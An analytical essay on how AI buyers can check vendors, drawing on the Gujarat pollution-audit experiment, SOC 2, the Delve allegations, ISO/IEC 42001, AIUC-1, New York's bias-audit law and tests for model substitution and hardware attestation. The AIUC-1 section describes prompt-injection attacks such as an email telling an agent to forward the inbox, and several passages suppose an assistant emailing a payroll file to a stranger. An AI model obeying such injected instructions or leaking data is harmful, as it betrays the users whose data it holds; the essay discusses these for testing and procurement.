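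The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Certified auditors visited each plant three times a year and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

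Many auditors can't have taken all the samples that they reported, because plants paid them too little. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, about $200. This happened even though auditors could lose their certification for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

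The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly put 233 under a new one for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
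4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning of it.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gas. The engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

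The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the unrounded values in the other two and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Plant chooses and pays auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings over the limit that auditors passed | about 65% | about 14% |

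A buyer almost never gets to see how often plants that break the rules pass inspection. A pass was weak evidence that a plant was clean under the old system and fairly strong evidence under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

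About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Nearly all the fall was in water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, but the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants.

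The regulator's enforcement pattern explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports changed behaviour only at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks would let auditors pocket the difference, and re-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that part, but plants did not get it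 at random. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. On tentative estimates, the new system cost $1,300 a plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

In 2012 the regulator approved a version of it with random assignment, set fees and re-checks, and introduced that version in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research.

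### What a second inspector can check

In both Bangladesh and Gujarat, someone other than the factory chose the inspector, and a bad report could cost the factory money. The Accord let the buyers pay but gave unions half the votes, rather than assigning inspectors at random, since a brand that wants low prices and on-time delivery may, like the factory, prefer not to hear about structural defects. AI buyers could also ask who appoints and pays a model's evaluators. The effect of publishing reports is harder to judge. Publication probably helped in Bangladesh, because unions could see which repairs were late, but the Gujarat regulator got results from reports that went only to it and the plant.

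A re-check works only if the condition being checked persists. An engineer can return ten days later, sample the same waste pipe and compare the numbers because the plant is still producing roughly the same pollution. But if a manager threatened a worker on Tuesday, a second auditor on Friday has nothing to measure.

Physical conditions also differ in how long they last. A strengthened column will still be there next year, but a guard can lock a door hours after an inspector finds it open. The Accord dealt with this partly by requiring factories to remove locks, since a missing lock is much easier to verify than a promise to leave a gate open. In 2013, 97% of its factories had lockable or collapsible gates on their escape routes. By March 2018, 96.5% of factories had fixed the problem.

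Other hazards come back, or appear for the first time, between visits. Of the 156,325 hazards in the 2026 figures, inspectors found 60,413 on follow-up inspections. The first inspector probably overlooked some of these, but a certificate based on a single visit would not have reflected them in either case.

Workers are the best witnesses to abuses that leave nothing to inspect, because they are there every day. The Accord let them complain confidentially to the safety inspector about health and safety, and Anner reports that it had investigated and resolved 183 complaints by 2018. That is a small number for a programme covering more than two million workers, perhaps because few of them had anything to report or because many were still afraid to. The Accord also got some illegally dismissed workers their jobs back.

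## Security reports, management certificates and bias audits of AI vendors

Companies that buy AI software mostly send their vendors questionnaires rather than inspectors. In *Audits, not essays*, Voica describes the requests customers send to Synthesia, the AI avatar video company where he is head of corporate affairs. Customers ask to see the controls on Synthesia's AI, matched to their own policies, with proof that someone has audited those controls. They also ask how the company detects and reports incidents, and which outside suppliers handle which data. Answering used to take Synthesia's lawyers and security staff months.

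A questionnaire is a paperwork condition because it contains only the vendor's own answers. Vendors therefore attach documents from outsiders, usually a SOC 2 report on security. Some now add an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how they manage AI.

### What an accountant tests for SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 audit reports for companies that hold other people's data. The vendor's management describes its system and lists its controls, the routines that are supposed to keep the system secure. An independent accounting firm then tests those controls and gives an opinion. Every report must cover security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period,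 usually three to twelve months.

One control might require the vendor to close a departing employee's account within one working day. At an AI vendor, that account might give access to customers' conversations or to the model itself. For a Type I report, the accountant checks that the vendor has a sensible procedure. For a Type II report, the accountant might pick 25 of the year's 140 departures and compare each leaving date with the account's closing date in the logs. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report lists them as exceptions.

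If seven of the 140 accounts had stayed open too long, a random sample of 25 would miss all seven about a quarter of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect but weaker evidence against occasional lapses, which may be enough to let a thief in.

The systems and period a security report covers matter as much as the tests. Suppose a start-up sells a legal assistant that runs on a larger company's model. The start-up's report will often exclude the larger company's controls, so a law firm could read the whole report without learning who can see its documents once they reach the model. If the report covers the year to June and the law firm signs in November, the vendor typically fills the gap with a letter from its own management saying that nothing important has changed.

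An ordinary SOC 2 report contains no test of how a model behaves. A vendor could list "we test each model before release" as a control, but the accountant would only check that the tests took place, not repeat them or judge their quality. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer business customers SOC 2 Type II reports, which are reasonable evidence that the two companies control access to customer data but almost no evidence of whether an assistant will email a payroll file to a stranger.

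A coalition can still benefit from SOC 2 reports. A contract clause can require the vendor to deliver, by 31 March each year, a Type II report that covers a named product and contains an accountant's opinion with no serious qualification. This clause is easy to enforce because an arbitrator can check whether the report arrived and read the opinion, but it is worth much less if the accountant never did the tests.

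### The allegations against Delve

In late 2025, a few hundred customers of Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through security audits, received an email claiming that their audit reports were fraudulent. The email also claimed that Delve had left their draft reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Employees of several customers compared notes and published their conclusions in March 2026 in *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

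Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000, then charged it $6,000 with a second security certification and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired hackers to break in) included. According to the article, Delve's platform offered the company minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three made-up security incidents and a list of ten standard risks, all of which it could accept with a few clicks. Delve published a web page crediting the company with a penetration test and data recovery drills that it never did. When customers worried that none of this would get past an auditor, Delve told them it had never failed an audit.

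The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. Under the accountants' rules, whoever sets up the controls can't also vouch for them. DeepDelver claims that over 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had gone through one of two audit firms, which simply approved what Delve gave them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts the number of SOC 2 reports in the leak at 494, and WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of them were nearly identical and had the same typo.

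Delve denies this. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Delve attributed the reports' similarity to standard industry templates (Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*). A shared template would explain identical wording and a repeated typo, but not the test results that the critics say appeared in drafts before the customer had handed over any evidence.

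Much less is established, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. WeMoral reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it and that a class action followed. Reports conflict on whether the AI company Lovable was a customer. Inc. reported that Lovable was moving to a rival, while Infinity Compliance reported Lovable's statement that it was not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver had not verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously (*SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*), which seems about right.

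Even if every allegation is false, the episode shows how little buyers could have noticed on their own. A bank that received one of these reports from a supplier would have seen an ordinary document with an audit firm's name on it, and could not have known that hundreds of other companies had the same one. A coalition of forty members could find this out by comparing their suppliers' reports. Vendors usually provide SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement, so the members would have to negotiate the right to share them.

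Buyers could also ask what the audit cost and how often the auditor finds exceptions. A price of $6,000 for two certifications and 200 hours of hacking should make them as suspicious as the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat. Careless checking could also leave buyers liable. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

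### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Buyers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an honest audit if they misunderstand what the auditors examined. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. To be certified, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, put someone in charge, review its own performance and correct what goes wrong. An auditor from a certification body checks that it does these things. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

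A management-system certificate shows that an organisation has certain procedures, not that its product performs to a given level. The organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, one vendor might accept its assistant leaking a customer's files once in every million conversations and another once in every thousand. Both could be certified if they assessed that risk and followed their own procedures.

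Synthesia obtained the certificate in 2024 and, according to Voica, was the first generative AI company to do so. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Each certificate has a scope statement that describes the activities it covers in a sentence or two. Here is an invented example in the usual style: "The AI management system supporting the development, deployment and operation of the company's assistant and programming interface, in accordance with its Statement of Applicability, version 3."

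The certificate covers the company's management system and mentions the assistant only to show which work the procedures apply to. A buyer could misread it as saying that an auditor had examined the assistant. Because the scope doesn't name a version of the model, the company can replace the model and keep its certificate. Research models that only its own staff use may fall outside the scope, however capable they are. The Statement of Applicability lists which of the standard's controls the company has adopted and explains why it left out the others. Companies rarely publish it, so a buyer who wants to know what "in accordance with" means in practice has to ask for it.

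The company would also not necessarily lose its certificate if the model behaved badly. If the assistant emailed the payroll file to a stranger, the auditor would check whether staff had logged the incident, looked for the cause and changed something. A company that did this after each of five leaks might well be in better standing with its auditor than one that had a single leak and lost the records.

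The certificate still has some value. A vendor that has never thought about who is responsible for its AI would have to do some real work to get one, and an organisation that records its failures has a better chance of fixing them. But the certificate is evidence about the organisation, so a coalition should look elsewhere for evidence about the product.

### Testing the product: AIUC-1

Some newer schemes try to fill that gap by testing AI products directly. The best known is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending emails or editing files). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits, according to the security specialist Zeltser.

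According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, certification begins with AIUC's staff helping the company close gaps in its policies and technology. The staff then run simulated attacks on the company's agent, using thousands of scenarios that AIUC derives from real incidents. The tests include prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the inbox. They also check for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Schellman then reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

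A careless vendor would find these tests much harder to pass than a request for a written policy, and quarterly testing partly accounts for changes to the product. In Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC founder and a Schellman representative, the certificate's promoters argue that nobody can water it down, because an agent either passes the thousands of attacks or fails. But this depends on what counts as passing. An agent that resisted 99% of 5,000 attacks would still have failed 50, and a criminal needs only one that works. Buyers should ask for the failure rate for each type of attack as well as the certificate.

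Buyers should also look at who funds the certifier and the assessor. AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and its own founders came from Anthropic, McKinsey and two AI safety organisations, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC helps customers prepare for the test, runs the test and earns more as more of them get certified. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That helps, but the applicant presumably pays its bill, as factories pay for many social audits.

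AIUC ties its certificate to insurance through Lloyd's of London, so somebody on the testing side loses money when a certified agent does damage. This is a good idea, and SOC 2 has no equivalent. It works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as when a chatbot promises refunds the company doesn't owe, because insurers learn quickly from claims and can raise the premium. Like liability for outcomes, insurance does much less about rare disasters.

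The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now lets companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud providers' security credentials, so buyers will see the mark more often. They will still need to find out which agent the vendor had tested, since a vendor may sell many.

### Whether buyers can use what they get

A model card is a developer's summary of what a model is for, how it scored on tests and where it is known to fail. In March 2026 techUK, a British technology trade association, held a workshop for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. Participants reported that buyers rarely request model cards, mainly because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them (techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026)). They also complained that vendors disclose too little and that buyers lack the leverage or knowledge to demand more.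 Some vendors switch on AI features in products that customers have already bought, sometimes without telling them.

These are impressions from a half-day meeting, and techUK's summary doesn't give a figure for "rarely", but they are plausible. A procurement officer who reads that a model scored 71% on some benchmark can't tell whether that is good enough for sorting insurance claims, and the developer's test may have little in common with that job. Government testing does not solve this because, as Raconteur points out, the UK's AI Security Institute looks for ways around a frontier model's safeguards but does not assess what the model would do in a particular organisation.

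Voica is more optimistic about what buyers can use. He argues that they already understand audited standards, because they use the same ones for other software, and that vendors should submit to audits instead of publishing essays on AI safety. He says ISO/IEC 42001 significantly shortened the time Synthesia took to win contracts. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a buyer can check in seconds whether a certificate exists, and the vendor no longer has to answer two hundred questions.

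Both accounts can be right, because a document can be easy to use without containing much information. The procurement officer who can't interpret a model card can check for a certificate, which speeds up his work whether or not certified vendors are safer. Voica also limits his claim to companies that build products on top of models. He says their risks are familiar ones, such as privacy and security, while frontier laboratories may need different rules. Outside auditors have only recently begun to examine those laboratories.

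Synthesia's history supports testing products more than certifying management. In 2022 state actors used its software to make disinformation videos that its content moderation failed to catch. The company responded by banning news-like and political videos from non-enterprise accounts and letting the US standards agency NIST attack its safeguards. A customer could learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Synthesia has a procedure for such failures, but only an attack on the product would show how many videos still get through.

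There was also growing interest at the techUK workshop in certifying products as distinct from organisations. One American city has already tried something similar, with a law that requires each product to be measured.

### New York City and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the software for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023 (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

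The audit has to include impact ratios for sex and for race and ethnicity. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go through to the next stage, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (highest selection rate of any group)

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. If the tool screens 90 applicants for an accounting job, for example, the auditor uses the median of all 90 scores.

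| Group | Applicants | Sent to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 20 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.75 |

American regulators and courts have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The tool in the example falls below 0.8, but if it had sent one more woman to interview, its ratio would have been 0.81 and it would have passed. A ratio from a small sample is therefore an unreliable guide to how the tool treats women in general.

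The ratio is still a far better indicator than a written fairness policy, because anyone with the four counts can calculate it and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. Nothing else in AI procurement comes as close to a standard unit of measurement such as the megawatt-hour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also pool their data with other customers of the same vendor. If the employer in the example pooled its 90 applicants with 1,000 from a company where the tool chose 200 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women, the combined ratio for women would be 0.94. The employer could publish that figure, although the ratio for its own female applicants was 0.75.

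The city also set no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 may publish the result and keep using the tool, since DCWP's guidance does not require employers to act on an audit (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). The employer could still face a discrimination claim under other laws, and the audit would be evidence against it.

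### Who decides whether the law applies

An employer has to commission the audit only if its software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, software does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The law applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to hire, and the interview and CV 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer changes the weights to 30% for the score and 35% each for the interview and CV, even though the software and its treatment of women are the same. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the law has no formal way to challenge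 an employer's decision that it is exempt. According to the human resources association SHRM, an earlier version covered most such tools, but the city narrowed the scope late in the drafting.

Wright and colleagues tested the law by having 155 students act as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

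The study could not show that the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses, or may have commissioned an audit and withheld an embarrassing result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the rest are breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't really covered.

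The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the result may differ for warehouses and supermarkets. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But other counts are low too. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Hiring software could be mostly fair, or many tools could be biased and the employers using them may not have published their results. The figures would look much the same in either case. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives plaintiffs evidence for a discrimination case. It can instead decide that its tool assists too little in hiring decisions for the law to apply, and publish nothing. If that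 decision is wrong, the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more.

The law therefore lets employers with bad impact ratios avoid publishing them, even though anyone could check a published ratio. Almost every employer that publishes a ratio reports one above 0.8, so such a ratio is weak evidence that its software is fairer than other employers' software. A missing report is no more informative, because careful employers that don't use such software and careless employers that do both publish nothing. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, similarly concluded that the law fails to define clearly which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, and that it has not created a working system of audits.

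### What the enforcers missed

A determined regulator might have made up for some of this by demanding that employers explain how they weighted their tools. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. This is partly because job seekers can't complain about software they don't know about, and partly because the city's 311 helpline misdirected complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called 311 posing as people with complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

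DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. DCWP's reviewers had not used the department's own workbook for such cases or asked the city's technology office for help. As in Gujarat, a second inspection found much more than the first, though here the regulator had carried out the first one.

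DCWP took the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). It was therefore checking companies that had already acknowledged the law applied to them, and would have missed any employer that had wrongly exempted itself.

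DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to look into why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators itself, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises, because an employer that exempts itself has little to fear if DCWP doesn't look for violators.

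The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, bringing larger cases and warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). The mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, and it has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale's account of the department's first ten months under Levine mentions Local Law 144 but no case under it. Connecticut's law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits (Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

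A buyer coalition could avoid the worst of these problems more easily than a city can. Local Law 144 binds only employers, although most of them lease the software from vendors that hold the model and its training data. Employers that bought together could make the vendor responsible for the audit and name the covered products in the contract, so that a missing audit would be a breach no matter how much weight each employer gave the score. They could also require separate ratios for each customer's applicants, so that a good average across customers would not hide a bad result for one of them, and collect all the reports in one place where members could compare them. Some members would probably resist the requirement for separate ratios, because a lawyer could demand an employer's ratio in a lawsuit.

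## Checking the service itself: data handling and model identity

Buyers can check fairly easily, without an auditor, which model version a service is using. Every answer is a sample of that model's output, and a customer can collect thousands of answers without anyone's permission. It is harder to check where the vendor processes prompts (the text customers send), whether it keeps them and whether it trains on them, because breaking those conditions doesn't change the answers.

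### Which model is answering

Most business customers reach a model through an API, a programming interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. A contract may name version 4.2, but the customer sees only the text. The vendor can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantized one, which has its internal numbers rounded to use less memory. Safety tests of version 4.2 would then be weak evidence about the model the customer is using.

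Some developers, including Meta, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a reference copy and compare it with a provider's version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Their main set asked the model to continue random snippets of Wikipedia articles.
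2. Send each prompt ten times to the API and ten times to the reference copy. One answer isn't enough, because models choose words partly at random and even an honest API rarely repeats itself.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are:

   distance = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the API set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

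5. Work out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the API is probably serving something else.

Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average and answers from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

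In simulations, the test caught a typical hidden change, such as quantization, about 77% of the time, though it was much weaker against the mildest quantization. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Each test cost a dollar or less.

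A difference doesn't prove fraud, since it can also come from a bug or an undisclosed setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. He disclosed this, and the researchers showed no provider the results before publication, but a coalition would do better to hire a tester with no such ties.

A dishonest provider can make the test much less useful. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test did no better than chance if a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a quantized model. A provider could also learn to recognise test prompts and send those to the genuine model. A coalition should therefore draw its prompts from its members' ordinary work and change them often.

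A strict test will also wrongly flag honest providers for substitution, because they choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies reports that once it had adjusted the 2024 test to tolerate these differences, the test caught none of the cases in which a provider had swapped 10% of the answers. The company's own method measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. It corrects for the provider's settings, which shift all the answers together, and then counts the few outliers that a substitute model produces.

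With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. However, when the requests imitated an ordinary user's, it never detected substitution with the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform. These are a company's results for its own method, which works only if the tester has the claimed model's weights.

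The contract also has to allow for false alarms. If an honest vendor fails a weekly test 5% of the time by chance, the coalition will accuse it two or three times a year. A failure should therefore trigger a second test with fresh prompts, then a right to see the vendor's server logs, and only then a penalty. The coalition should also store dated copies of the model's answers with a neutral party, because an arbitrator can't test a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

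### Models with no reference copy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, but a customer who buys one through a reseller can compare it with the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three unofficial resellers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to specially chosen prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. These resellers operate in a grey market that a coalition would presumably avoid, so the failure rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary vendors. A pass also covered only the days of the test, since a reseller can switch models later.

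A customer who buys directly from the developer can only compare the service with its own past behavior. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next words along with the text, and a lasting shift in those probabilities means that something behind the API has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They estimate that monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and the other two would not share details.

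Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on a large marketplace returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for them by searching for prompts at which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model alters which one it favors. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

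Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or a bug. A buyer can instead require notice of any change that measurably alters the answers, whatever the cause. This requirement would also catch faults that the vendor has missed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Proving which software handles the data

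Sampling a model's outputs cannot show whether a vendor keeps prompts or bills accurately. Vendors charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that overstating the number of tokens leaves no trace in the text. To check what happens inside the vendor's machines, a customer needs evidence from those machines.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from computer hardware about which software it is running. It relies on an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the loaded software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs the hash along with an encryption key that the enclave has just made.

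The customer's computer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can decrypt it. If the vendor adds a line of code that copies every prompt to a disk, the hash no longer matches and the customer's computer does not send the prompt. This prevents the breach, whereas most contract terms let a buyer punish one afterwards.

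Several large companies now run AI services this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. In June 2026, Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it combines protections in NVIDIA's graphics chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Google also runs its own service, Private AI Compute, and Meta runs Private Processing.

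These are mostly consumer products, but businesses can get similar protection. Google Cloud rents out machines with confidential graphics chips and has released free software for encrypting prompts. The slowdown seems modest. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a small model on one NVIDIA chip processed 2.9% less text with the protection on when serving 64 requests at once, and 15.4% less when serving one.

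The customer still has to trust the chip maker, which could in principle sign false statements. The problem is greatest with Google's service, because Google designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres. An outside security firm concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", according to The Hacker News (2025). Apple partly addresses the problem by requiring attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, so two companies would have to fail or collude for the safeguard to break.

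Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing. The vendor or its cloud host houses the machines, so it is better placed than any outsider to try. Customers can at least refuse chips that lack the latest fixes, since the signed statement also covers the firmware.

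Attestation also shows only that certain code ran, not that the code is safe. A hash is meaningless to a customer unless someone independent has read the software it identifies, and even that review would not reveal how the model behaves. An assistant running in a correctly attested enclave could still email the payroll file to a stranger.

### Running the audit inside the hardware

Attestation can, however, tie a test result to a particular model. Developers don't want to hand their weights to an auditor, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions, because a developer could train its model on them. Schnabl and colleagues propose that both sides send their secrets, encrypted, to an enclave that neither controls. The enclave runs the test and publishes only the score and the hashes of the model and the test, signed together. When a customer later uses the service, another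 enclave checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash as the audited one. If the vendor swaps the model, the customer's computer can detect that the old score no longer applies.

Their prototype ran three standard tests on a small Llama model inside Amazon's enclaves. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it costs on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The researchers think a version on confidential graphics chips might cost about five times as much as normal.

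Even the higher price, $58 for a million tokens, is small for an occasional audit. Speed was a bigger problem, because at 1.84 tokens a second, a million tokens would take more than six days. The researchers also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. Frontier models are far larger, so an auditor might have to test a compressed version instead. The signature also can't improve a poor test, and what such tests measure is a separate problem.

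A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, in this case the model's weights. The vendor would publish a fingerprint of the weights and attach a proof to its answers.

The difficulty is computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the paper extrapolates from another system's speed and estimates that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for one stage and 18 for the next.

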